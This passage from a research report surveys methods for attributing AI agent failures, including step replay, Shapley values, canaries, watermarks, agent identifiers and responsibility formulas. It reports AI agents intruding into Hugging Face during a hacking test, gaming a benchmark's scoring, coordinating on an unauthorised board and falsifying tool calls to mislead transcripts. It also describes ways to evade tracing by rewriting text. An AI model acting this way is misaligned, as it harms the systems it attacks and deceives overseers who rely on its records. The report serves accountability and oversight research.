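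Grok 4.7 had the highest average score, 51.3 points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ranking also depended on the measure. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models more often than any other model did, in 87 per cent of the runs, but ranked only eighth at repairing them. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1, so the shortcut that Naagarajan and Streif found did not work here. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a repair can work without being made at the earliest cause of the failure.

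### Redrawing a step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, avoids having to decide what the correct action would have been. Language models choose their actions partly at random, so one can ask the same model to choose again and see how much the outcome depends on that choice. The procedure is:

1. Restore the exact text the model had before step $k$, with all earlier steps as they were.
2. Let the model choose step $k$ again, without any correction or hint.
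3. Let the agent continue to the end, making new choices at every later step.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run, using a confidence interval.

For the four steps of the unauthorised transaction, 100 repetitions per step might give these results (invented numbers):

| Redrawn step | Runs that end with the order |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Search | 38 |
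| 2. Plan | 40 |
| 3. Order | 100 |
| 4. Message to the client | 100 |

The search appears slightly more important than the plan. But it could appear important even if the assistant found the same brochure in every repetition, because resampling the search also resamples the plan that follows. Any step before the one that matters will look important for the same reason.

Shah therefore chooses the last step whose confidence interval excludes zero, rather than the step with the largest effect, and calls it the point of commitment. Here that step is the plan. Once the assistant had written it, redrawing the remaining steps never prevented the order.

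### When two steps fail only together

Redrawing one step at a time gives misleading results if a failure needed two mistakes. Suppose the assistant places the order only if it both wrongly records the client's approval and picks the fraudulent product, and that it makes each mistake 30 per cent of the time when it chooses again. The chance of the bad outcome then depends on which of the original choices the investigator keeps:

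| Original choices kept | Chance of the bad outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| The approval only | 30% |
| The product only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

If the approval came first, redrawing it also redraws the product, so the chance of failure falls from 100 to 9 per cent, an effect of 91 points. Redrawing only the product lowers the chance to 30 per cent, an effect of 70 points. These two effects add up to 161 points, although the two mistakes together raised the chance by only 91 points.

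The Shapley value divides the 91 points without counting any of them twice. It adds the causes one at a time, records how much each one changes the outcome, and averages over every order in which one could add them. For $n$ steps, the share of step $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

where $S$ is the set of steps that come before $i$ in a given order, and $v(S)$ is the chance of the bad outcome when the steps in $S$ keep their original choices and the model redraws the rest.

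Two steps can come in two orders. The approval raises the chance by 21 points (from 9 to 30 per cent) if it comes first, and by 70 points (from 30 to 100 per cent) if it comes second, for an average of 45.5 points. By symmetry, the product has the same average, so the two shares add up to 91 points.

Shah tested the method on a synthetic example with the same structure and a third step that had no effect. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two joint causes and about 0 to the third step. The total was 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91. The effects of redrawing single steps again added up to more than the exact value.

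The number of orders grows from 24 for four steps to more than 3.6 million for ten, and each value of $v$ needs many re-runs. Shah therefore averages over a random sample of orders, which makes the shares less precise.

Equal shares can also call for different repairs. If both mistakes were necessary for the failure, and the model would never repeat either one, each gets half and fixing one prevents the failure. If each mistake was enough on its own, as with Suzy and Billy's rocks, each also gets half, but fixing only one changes nothing. An engineer choosing a repair therefore needs the chance of failure for each combination of fixes as well as the shares.

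### Fresh or original randomness

Mahale uses a chain of four steps to show how much depends on the random numbers in a replay. Each step has the value 0 or 1:

- An idle step is 0 or 1 with equal chance and affects nothing.
- A retrieval is 0 or 1 with equal chance.
- Another idle step is 0 or 1 with equal chance and affects nothing.
- A tool call copies the retrieval 90 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

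The outcome is half the retrieval plus half the tool call. In the original run, the values were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows how much the average outcome changes when one redraws each step:

| Redrawn step | Later steps use fresh randomness | Later steps use the original randomness | Later steps keep their original values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
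| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Shah's method uses fresh randomness, so redrawing the first idle step also redraws the retrieval. The average outcome then falls to 0.5, as it does when one redraws the retrieval itself. Redrawing the second idle step leaves the retrieval at 1 but redraws the tool call, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, the same as redrawing the tool call itself. Mahale proves that in this chain both pairs of scores match on every run, so more repetitions can't distinguish the idle steps from the ones that matter.

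With the original randomness, each later step reuses its stored random number. The tool call's number was 0.77, and any number below 0.9 makes it copy the retrieval. Redrawing an idle step now changes nothing, so both idle steps score exactly 0. Redrawing the retrieval gives 0 half the time, and the tool call then copies the 0, so the average outcome is 0.5. The last column gives the retrieval's direct effect, measured with the tool call fixed at 1. This effect is half the retrieval's total effect, and the other half passes through the tool call.

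However, a score of 0 does not prove that a step was idle. On about one run in ten, the tool call's random number is 0.9 or higher, and the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. One of the two is then always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval is, and the retrieval scores exactly 0 even though its direct effect is 0.25 in size. It also scores 0 on these runs with fresh randomness. This exact cancellation happens only because the two steps have equal weight, a setting Mahale kept as the worst case for the method. It never happened at the five other weights tested.

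Mahale then compared two ways of identifying the responsible step on 60 runs of the chain. Shah's rule, which picks the last step that still matters with fresh randomness, gave the tool call every time. Picking the step with the largest effect under the original randomness gave the retrieval 52 times. The other eight runs are about as many as one would expect to have a retrieval score of 0.

Mahale does not conclude that either method is wrong. Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became settled, which here is the tool call, because until then there was still a small chance of a different result. The other method finds the step whose own value made the most difference. An expert who reports "the responsible step" should therefore say which of the two they mean. The result of Shah's rule can also depend on the number of repetitions. The tool call's effect is only 0.05, so with 20 repetitions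 its interval could easily include zero, and the rule might select an earlier step.

Neither method works on a step where the model always makes the same choice. If the poisoned model plans to buy the fraudulent product every time it reads the brochure, redrawing the plan changes nothing, and the plan's measured effect is 0 no matter how much damage it did. Mahale recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original. If it never differed, the investigator has learned nothing about that step's influence and would have to deliberately substitute a different action.

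### From simulations to live systems

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that most published explanations of agent failures still come from reading finished logs. They had language models classify 41 papers on the subject and found that at most three, depending on how one counts, restored a run to an intermediate state and let the same agent continue.

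They also found that no existing replay method reports how closely its restored runs match the original. To see whether this matters, they saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence, and once the researchers added it, all the copies matched the original.

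An investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem, as would one who compared only the final results, which were the same in every case. The agent in this test followed a fixed script, so it is still unknown how much such differences affect an agent run by a language model.

Restoring the conversation to an earlier step doesn't undo the agent's actions. If the agent sold a client's shares at step 5, deleting that step from the text it reads before step 6 does not bring the shares back. The agent would continue from a history that doesn't match the account. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that such a test measures only the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the full effect of the sale, the investigator has to restart the run from before the sale or restore the account as well.

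Researchers have tested these methods mainly where the agent's environment is easy to restore. Shah's evidence comes from synthetic examples and demonstrations with mocked tools, and Canale and Soulis used a simulated shop. Mahale planned an experiment to check whether the steps that monitoring software highlights are the ones that affect the outcome, but had no access to a live system and published only the plan. Nobody has yet shown that redrawing steps finds the right cause in a deployed agent whose tools move money or send emails. To try it on the financial assistant, the firm would need a copy of the order system that responds exactly as the real one did but places no orders.

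## Which account or organisation an action came from

The methods described so far assume that the investigator knows whose system acted. The financial firm's clients know this because they were using the firm's own assistant. But someone who gets a scam call from an agent, or whose server an agent attacks, may not know who runs the agent.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that tracing an agent to an account is difficult because the evidence is split between the victim and the vendor, the company that hosts the model. The victim has the agent's messages, its network traffic and the accounts it used on the victim's service. The vendor has the model's inputs and outputs, with the time of each call and the customer account behind it, but can't see what the agent did outside the model. The victim doesn't know which vendor to ask. Even if it guessed the right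 one, the vendor couldn't tell from a report of an attack at 02:28 which of the many sessions running at that minute was responsible.

Human attackers are also hard to identify, but investigators trace them by combining records from several companies. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for single incidents. They worry that agents can cause incidents much faster than people can investigate them, since each case needs its own investigation across several companies.

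### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that it had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had powered the agents. It could have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open model running on the attacker's own machines.

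Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents were using, and matched them to its own platform's logs. This gave it a detailed record of what the agents did, but no record of the account behind the model calls.

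The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking abilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company found out:

- **July 17.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19.** A security alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems led responders to an ExploitGym run. Nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face.
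- **July 20.** Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. When OpenAI passed this on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. Its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models the next day.

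Each company had held important evidence without recognising it. Hugging Face had the name of the server, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run on June 27, but its on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert on July 19 was partly luck, since OpenAI says it concerned activity that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the two companies might have taken much longer to make the connection.

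### What outside investigators could establish

After OpenAI identified itself, it was still unclear which models and agents had taken part, and why. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board.

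METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90 per cent because many had small gaps.

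The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents seemed more interested in how the test was scored. Many could already get the right answers by a shortcut but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check. Written reasoning can leave out real influences, but the victim's logs contained no comparable evidence of motive.

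METR could not fully trust the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified tool calls so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful falsification might leave no trace. The copy of the message board also dates from after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the board's contents in any important way, but cannot rule it out. A hash chain might not have helped, since it protects entries only after the software has written them.

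Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, even though it was one of the models under investigation. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

OpenAI chose the period METR investigated, June 26 to July 13, and could redact non-public information. METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR could not run the main model, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards and own investigation were adequate. The evidence for which organisation and models were involved is strong, but METR's work does not establish what in their training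 caused the behaviour.

### Placing a signal for the agent to read

The stolen credentials linked the two investigations because they were distinctive strings that both companies could recognise. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a link on purpose, with a planted signal called a canary:

1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a canary in something the agent will read. This could be a reply to the agent's message or a file on a server it is exploring.
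2. The authorised party notes when the agent read it, and sends the canary and a short time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the model inputs it logged in that window.
4. If a session matches, the vendor looks up the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or disclose the customer's identity through a legal process.

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19" in a customer-support message. In the tests, the search found every code planted in a conversation. The agent's software dropped some codes from web pages when it extracted or summarised the text before passing it to the model.

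An operator who wants to avoid detection can have another program rephrase everything before the model receives it, which destroys exact strings. For this case, Chocron and colleagues instead use properties of the content, which for conversations were 30 writing patterns. The authorised party secretly picks, for example, five of the 30, which allows 142,506 possible sets, and works them into its messages. The vendor runs a classifier over the sessions in the window and reports those in which it detects at least a certain number of the five.

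Suppose each property occurs independently in a fifth of ordinary conversations (an invented figure). All five then occur together in only 0.03 per cent of conversations, but at least three occur in 5.8 per cent. A lower threshold finds more of the marked sessions, including some where the classifier missed a property, but it also produces more false matches. The table gives results with five planted properties:

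| Setting | Properties required | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of properties and rewrites every one it finds, but doesn't know which five the authorised party chose. This made most of the searches in conversations fail. In a separate test with nine planted properties, 84.7 per cent of conversations were still found after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would make the agent less useful to its operator.

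Even a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would flag 150 unrelated conversations if 10,000 took place in the window. A stricter rule, which required six of nine properties, reduced the rate to 0.20 per cent, or 20 conversations, but found only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a shortlist for the vendor to review, and it would be poor evidence against a customer by itself.

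The tests used synthetic conversations, public web pages and 15 specially built hacking exercises, not a vendor's real logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The method has to reach the agent while it is still active, unless the victim already knows of some distinctive text that the agent read. It also works only for models that a vendor hosts, because an open model on the operator's own hardware leaves no vendor log to search. Hugging Face therefore could not have concluded much from finding no match. OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts, because no customer was running these agents.

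Operators don't have to register or reveal anything in advance, and the authorised party does not see unrelated sessions. The vendor's other customers lose some privacy, because the vendor must store their inputs, linked to their accounts, and scan everything from the chosen window. The method could not trace customers whose data the vendor agrees not to store. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest and rejects requests from anyone without a legitimate reason.

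### Marking what an agent writes

Sometimes the only evidence is text, such as a report that several companies' agents wrote together and someone pasted into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing, a method that gives each agent's writing its own statistical signature.

Each agent has a secret key. Before the agent picks a token, the key and the last few tokens determine a small change to the logits, which makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. The text still reads normally. An auditor with a register of all the keys can later calculate how well each token $j$ fits the key of agent $a$, written $x_j(a)$, and average this over a window of $w$ tokens that starts at token $t$:

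$$\text{score of agent } a = \frac{x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + \cdots + x_{t+w-1}(a)}{w}$$

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch, and a change in the pattern of scores suggests another agent took over.

In a simplified version, a token scores +1 if the key favoured it and −1 if not. If an agent picks favoured tokens 60 per cent of the time, its text averages 0.2 under its own key and about 0 under anyone else's. Over 100 tokens, chance typically moves the average by about 0.1, so the signature is visible. Short passages are hard to attribute because chance moves the average more, by about 0.2 over 25 tokens, which is enough to hide the signature.

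In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the correct agent. Two language models given only the text assigned less than 33 per cent correctly. The signatures did not significantly change a small Llama model's accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics.

Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs of failed runs. Three methods of prompting a language model then identified the agent responsible in at most 4 per cent of cases. Using the signatures to recover the names raised this to between 22 and 24 per cent, compared with 35 to 54 per cent on the original logs. An investigator who knows which agent wrote each passage must still find the mistake, which is harder.

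The method needs cooperation before anything goes wrong. Every agent must apply its key as it writes, which requires control over how the model picks tokens, and a trusted auditor must hold the register. Heavy rewriting weakens the signature, and Nian and colleagues did not test agents that try to remove or forge one. The companies don't have to show one another their logs, but whoever holds the register could recognise a registered agent's writing anywhere, including in text its user wanted to keep anonymous.

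Chocron and colleagues object that watermarks, which are signals hidden in a model's output, can at best identify the model, not the account that used it. A separate key for each account could solve this if someone recorded which key belonged to which account, but a malicious operator would have no reason to enrol.

A signature in text also can't identify an agent that leaves only actions behind. *TRACE* (2026) instead puts the watermark in the agent's choices among available actions, such as which tool to call. An investigator needs a record of those choices to check it. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) describes it as an open question whether such methods are reliable when the agent's circumstances change during a run.

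### Giving agents identifiers

A more direct approach is for agents to identify themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and operator. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), each identifier belongs to one instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and anyone dealing with that instance can look up information about it. According to the paper, identifiers are most useful where an agent can have a large effect, such as by making financial transactions.

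Tracing an action to an account or organisation requires the operator to attach an identifier to each request, the receiving service to record it, and someone to keep track of whom it belongs to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that services could refuse to deal with agents that have no identifier. It adds that an identifier could connect sub-agents to the agent that created them, so that nobody can hide a harmful task by dividing it among them.

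The Hugging Face case shows why the identifier has to distinguish individual agents. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credentials for an internal server, so a login alone did not show which agent had acted. On Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that other people had accidentally made public, so the account names pointed to people who had nothing to do with the attack. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that agent identifiers could be stolen too. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that cryptographic checks may be needed to confirm where an agent comes from.

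Identifiers also reveal more than canaries do, because agents show them all the time, not only after an incident. Services that received the same identifier could combine their records of what a user's agent had done, and attackers could use the identifier to single out a particular agent or user. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale.

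*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats identifiers for individual agents as a basic safeguard, but also recommends deciding in advance which people or organisations will be accountable. That way, accountability does not depend entirely on finding one decisive agent afterwards. There may have been no such agent in the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI was running all of the roughly 700 agents that took part. The agents passed work to one another, and in a random sample of 30 transcripts, METR found nine agents that had received assignments originating with the same coordinator.

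## Calculating degrees of responsibility

One company ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but harm from the financial assistant could involve three parties. Knowing what each party did doesn't settle how much of the harm it should answer for. Researchers have proposed several formulas for calculating each party's share.

An invented case makes them easy to compare. The unauthorised transaction needs the developer's flaw (A), which makes the model try to place the order. It also needs something that lets the order through. That can be the operator's permission (B), a setting that allows the assistant to trade without asking, or the user's approval (C), a click on a button. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the harm is

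$$H = A \wedge (B \vee C)$$

All three occurred, and nobody disputes these facts.

### From the but-for test to actual causes

The but-for test scores a factor 1 if the harm would not have happened without it, and 0 otherwise. The flaw scores 1 because there would have been no order without it. The permission scores 0 because the user's approval would have let the order through anyway, and the approval scores 0 because the permission would have done the same. This is another case of overdetermination. If the user had refused, the permission would have scored 1, so the operator avoids responsibility under this test only because the user approved the order.

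Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause repairs this by testing each factor under a contingency, which is a hypothetical setting of other parts of the case. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give its conditions:

1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. Under some contingency, changing the factor would have prevented the outcome.
3. Under the same contingency, leaving the factor as it was still produces the outcome, even if one returns any of the variables outside the contingency to their actual values.
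4. The cause includes nothing superfluous.

The permission is a cause because, in the contingency where the user refuses, the order goes through with the permission and fails without it. The approval is also a cause, by the same reasoning.

The third condition deals with cases where one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle shattered would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw meets the second condition. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If one keeps that fact while supposing that Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. His throw therefore fails the third condition, while Suzy's meets all four.

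Halpern later simplified the definition so that a contingency can hold other variables only at their actual values. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrate this version with a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects all women without checking theirs. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, since a man with her credit would have failed the check and a woman with good credit would still have been rejected. But if we hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check and change only her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was the cause. In the assistant's case, this version counts the permission and the approval as parts of one joint cause.

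Researchers are still looking for a definition of actual causation. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) report that no existing definition based on structural causal models handles both this kind of pre-emption and "switches", where a cause selects one of two routes to the same outcome. They propose a definition that combines dependence with the transmission of influence along a route. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers derives a definition from what it would contribute to communicating and learning a causal model, rather than from intuitions about examples.

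### How close a cause came to being decisive

An actual cause can be more or less important. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each voter is a cause of the victory, but each seems less responsible than if the result had been 6 to 5. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. In the 6–5 vote, any one of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so $k$ is 0 and each has degree 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others must switch first, so each has degree 1/6.

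For the unauthorised transaction, the flaw has degree 1. The permission has degree 1/2 because one other thing, the approval, must change before the permission matters. The approval has degree 1/2 for the same reason. The degrees add up to 2 here and to 6 in the 6–5 vote, so they are not shares of a single whole.

Dividing a fixed total among the factors requires a different rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages what each factor adds over every order of adding them. The harm becomes possible once the flaw and at least one of the other two factors are in place. The flaw completes this combination in the four of the six orders where it doesn't come first, and the permission and the approval each complete it in one.

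| Rule | Flaw | Permission | Approval | What the number means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| But-for test | 1 | 0 | 0 | Whether removing this factor alone would have prevented the harm |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How close this factor came to being decisive |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | This factor's share of the whole, if every order counts equally |

If the three parties split a loss of £60,000 in proportion to these numbers, the developer pays all of it under the but-for test. Under the degree of responsibility, the developer pays £30,000 and the operator and user pay £15,000 each. Under the Shapley value, the developer pays £40,000 and the other two pay £10,000 each.

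Other rules put the whole loss on someone else. The developer trained the model first, the operator then set the permission, and the user clicked last. A rule based only on this order would assign the whole loss to the operator, whose setting completed the conditions for harm. Advertisers often credit a sale to the customer's last click on an advertisement, and a similar rule would assign the whole loss to the user. No further fact about the transaction could show which rule is right, because the choice depends on the purpose, and someone has to decide whether that is to prevent a repeat, divide a bill or express disapproval.

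### Choosing the variables and the baseline

The numbers also depend on how the analyst describes the case. Suppose the flaw consisted of two mistakes by the developer, a poisoned training example and a missed safety check, and both were needed. If the analyst enters them as separate factors, each gets a Shapley value of 5/12. The developer's total rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and the operator's and user's shares each fall from 1/6 to 1/12, although nothing about the event has changed.

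The degree of responsibility has a similar weakness, since it depends on which variables the model includes and which contingencies the analyst allows. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a degree of 1/2 if the model contains only the two throws, because her throw makes a difference only if Billy doesn't throw. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, her degree is 1, because the analyst can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. If the analyst rejects this contingency as unreasonable because Billy never misses, her degree is 1/2 again.

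Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there is not necessarily a right model and considers this a strength of the approach. People who agree on the definition can then argue openly about which model describes the world better. This is a fair description of how such disputes should go, but it means an expert who reports a degree of responsibility also has to defend the list of variables.

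The result also depends on the baseline, meaning what would have replaced each factor. If the operator's permission would have been replaced by a ban on automatic trading, the permission made a difference, as described above. If it would have been replaced by the industry's usual limit of £100,000 per trade, the £60,000 order would have gone through even without the approval. Neither the permission nor the approval could then have made a difference, and all three rules give 1, 0 and 0. Whether to compare the operator with a cautious firm or a typical one depends on the standard it should have met.

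### Blame and what a party could foresee

The degree of responsibility takes no account of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations an agent considered possible before acting:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times \text{responsibility in situation } s$$

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After they fire and the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. If the marksman who fired the fatal shot had been certain that his rifle held blanks, he would still have degree of responsibility 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

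Suppose the operator in the three-party case thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a flaw in the model and an 80 per cent chance that a user would approve such an order. The permission's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if the flaw was present and the user approved (8 per cent), 1 if the flaw was present and the user refused (2 per cent), and 0 otherwise. The operator's degree of blame is 0.08 × 1/2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.06.

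Now suppose the developer had published a warning that the operator never read, and that would have led any reader to put the chance of a flaw at 50 per cent. The operator's degree of blame is 0.30 if judged by what it should have believed, and 0.50 if judged by what it knows after the event, when it has learned that the flaw was present and the user approved. Chockler and Halpern note that each of these three states of knowledge has been treated as relevant in some legal theories. They add that their definitions leave out intentions and the other actions an agent could have taken, which matter to moral blame.

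### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Investigators rarely know exactly what would have happened without a given factor, so Pearl defined probabilities for it. Let $H_{X=0}$ be whether the harm would have occurred if factor $X$ had been absent, and $H_{X=1}$ whether it would have occurred if $X$ had been present. The probabilities of necessity (PN), of sufficiency (PS), and of both together (PNS) are

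$$PN = P(H_{X=0} = 0 \mid X = 1, H = 1)$$

$$PS = P(H_{X=1} = 1 \mid X = 0, H = 0)$$

$$PNS = P(H_{X=1} = 1,\; H_{X=0} = 0)$$

PN is how often removing the factor would have prevented the harm, among cases in which both occurred. PS is how often adding the factor would have produced the harm, among cases in which neither occurred. PNS is calculated over all cases.

Suppose that, across many deployments of similar assistants, the flaw is present in 10 per cent of cases, the permission in 50 per cent and the approval in 80 per cent, all independently. The formulas then give:

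| Factor | PN | PS | PNS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Permission | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Approval | 50% | 5% | 5% |

The permission's PN is 20 per cent because that is how often the user would have refused. The approval's PN is higher only because operators grant the permission less often than users click the button. If the investigator also takes into account that this user approved, the permission's PN falls to zero, which matches the but-for result. Urbaniak and colleagues also distinguish a population-level reading, which uses only the factor and the outcome, from an individual one, which uses the other known facts too.

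Probabilities of necessity can't serve as shares either, because they can add up to more than 100 per cent. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considers a worker with lung cancer who smoked and was exposed to asbestos. The risk of cancer was 0.12 per cent with neither exposure, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone and 4.51 per cent with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, the probability that smoking was necessary is 1 − 0.67/4.51 = 85 per cent and the probability that asbestos was necessary is 1 − 0.95/4.51 = 79 per cent, a total of 164 per cent.

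Luo and colleagues instead sort patients into types by what would have given them cancer: only smoking, only asbestos, either one alone, only the two combined, or neither, because they would have developed it anyway. They assign 100 per cent of the responsibility to a cause that acted alone and 50 per cent each to two active causes. Averaged over the types, smoking accounts for 51.8 per cent of the responsibility, asbestos for 45.6 per cent, and background factors for 2.7 per cent.

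The four risks don't determine how many patients belong to each type. This unknown quantity cancels out under the equal split, but it may not under another rule. By Luo and colleagues' formulas, between 67 and 79 per cent of these patients needed both exposures. If a court held the employer fully responsible for those cases, the share for asbestos would rise from 46 per cent to between 79 and 85 per cent, with the same medical data. The method also covers only two causes that don't affect each other, and it assumes that nothing else explains the differences in risk.

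### Agents that respond to one another

The formulas so far treat the three parties' acts as independent, but one party's act often depends on another's. Suppose the user approved only because the screen showed that the operator had already allowed automatic trading. Without the operator's permission, the user would have refused and there would have been no order, so the permission now passes the but-for test.

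*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) adapts the definition of a cause to sequences of decisions by several agents. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and puts poison in the wine, and the victim dies. Halpern's simplified definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim would have survived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

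Their definition starts with a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that point in the alternative course of events. Otherwise it is part of the contingency. This leaves only the assassin as a cause of the death.

An agent's degree of responsibility is a weighted average over all the causes found:

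$$\frac{\sum_c b_c \, (m_c / k_c)}{\sum_c b_c}$$

For each cause $c$ and its contingency, $m_c$ is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause, and $k_c$ is the total number of actions that must change, excluding the agent's own actions in the contingency. This exclusion prevents a backup plan from reducing the agent's responsibility. An assassin who would have poisoned the water later if the first attempt had not happened has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's rule, because two actions must change, but 1 under this one. The same would apply to an AI agent programmed to retry a blocked order. The analyst chooses the weight $b_c$.

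Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a simulated card game between two teams of two, in which players bid cards for prizes. They looked for the actions that kept one team from winning, in 50 games at each of five deck sizes. When each player had six cards, Halpern's definition wrongly counted at least two of the team's 12 actions as parts of causes in half of the games. Correcting such errors changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method.

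The division of responsibility also depended on the weights. In one five-card game that ended in a draw, the researchers found 19 different combinations of causes and contingencies. As they gave weight to more of the details of these combinations, most of the responsibility shifted from one player to the other. They also assumed that they knew every player's strategy and all the random draws, and they searched all possible alternatives, so the method is far from ready for use on a deployed system.

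### Adding knowledge to the formula

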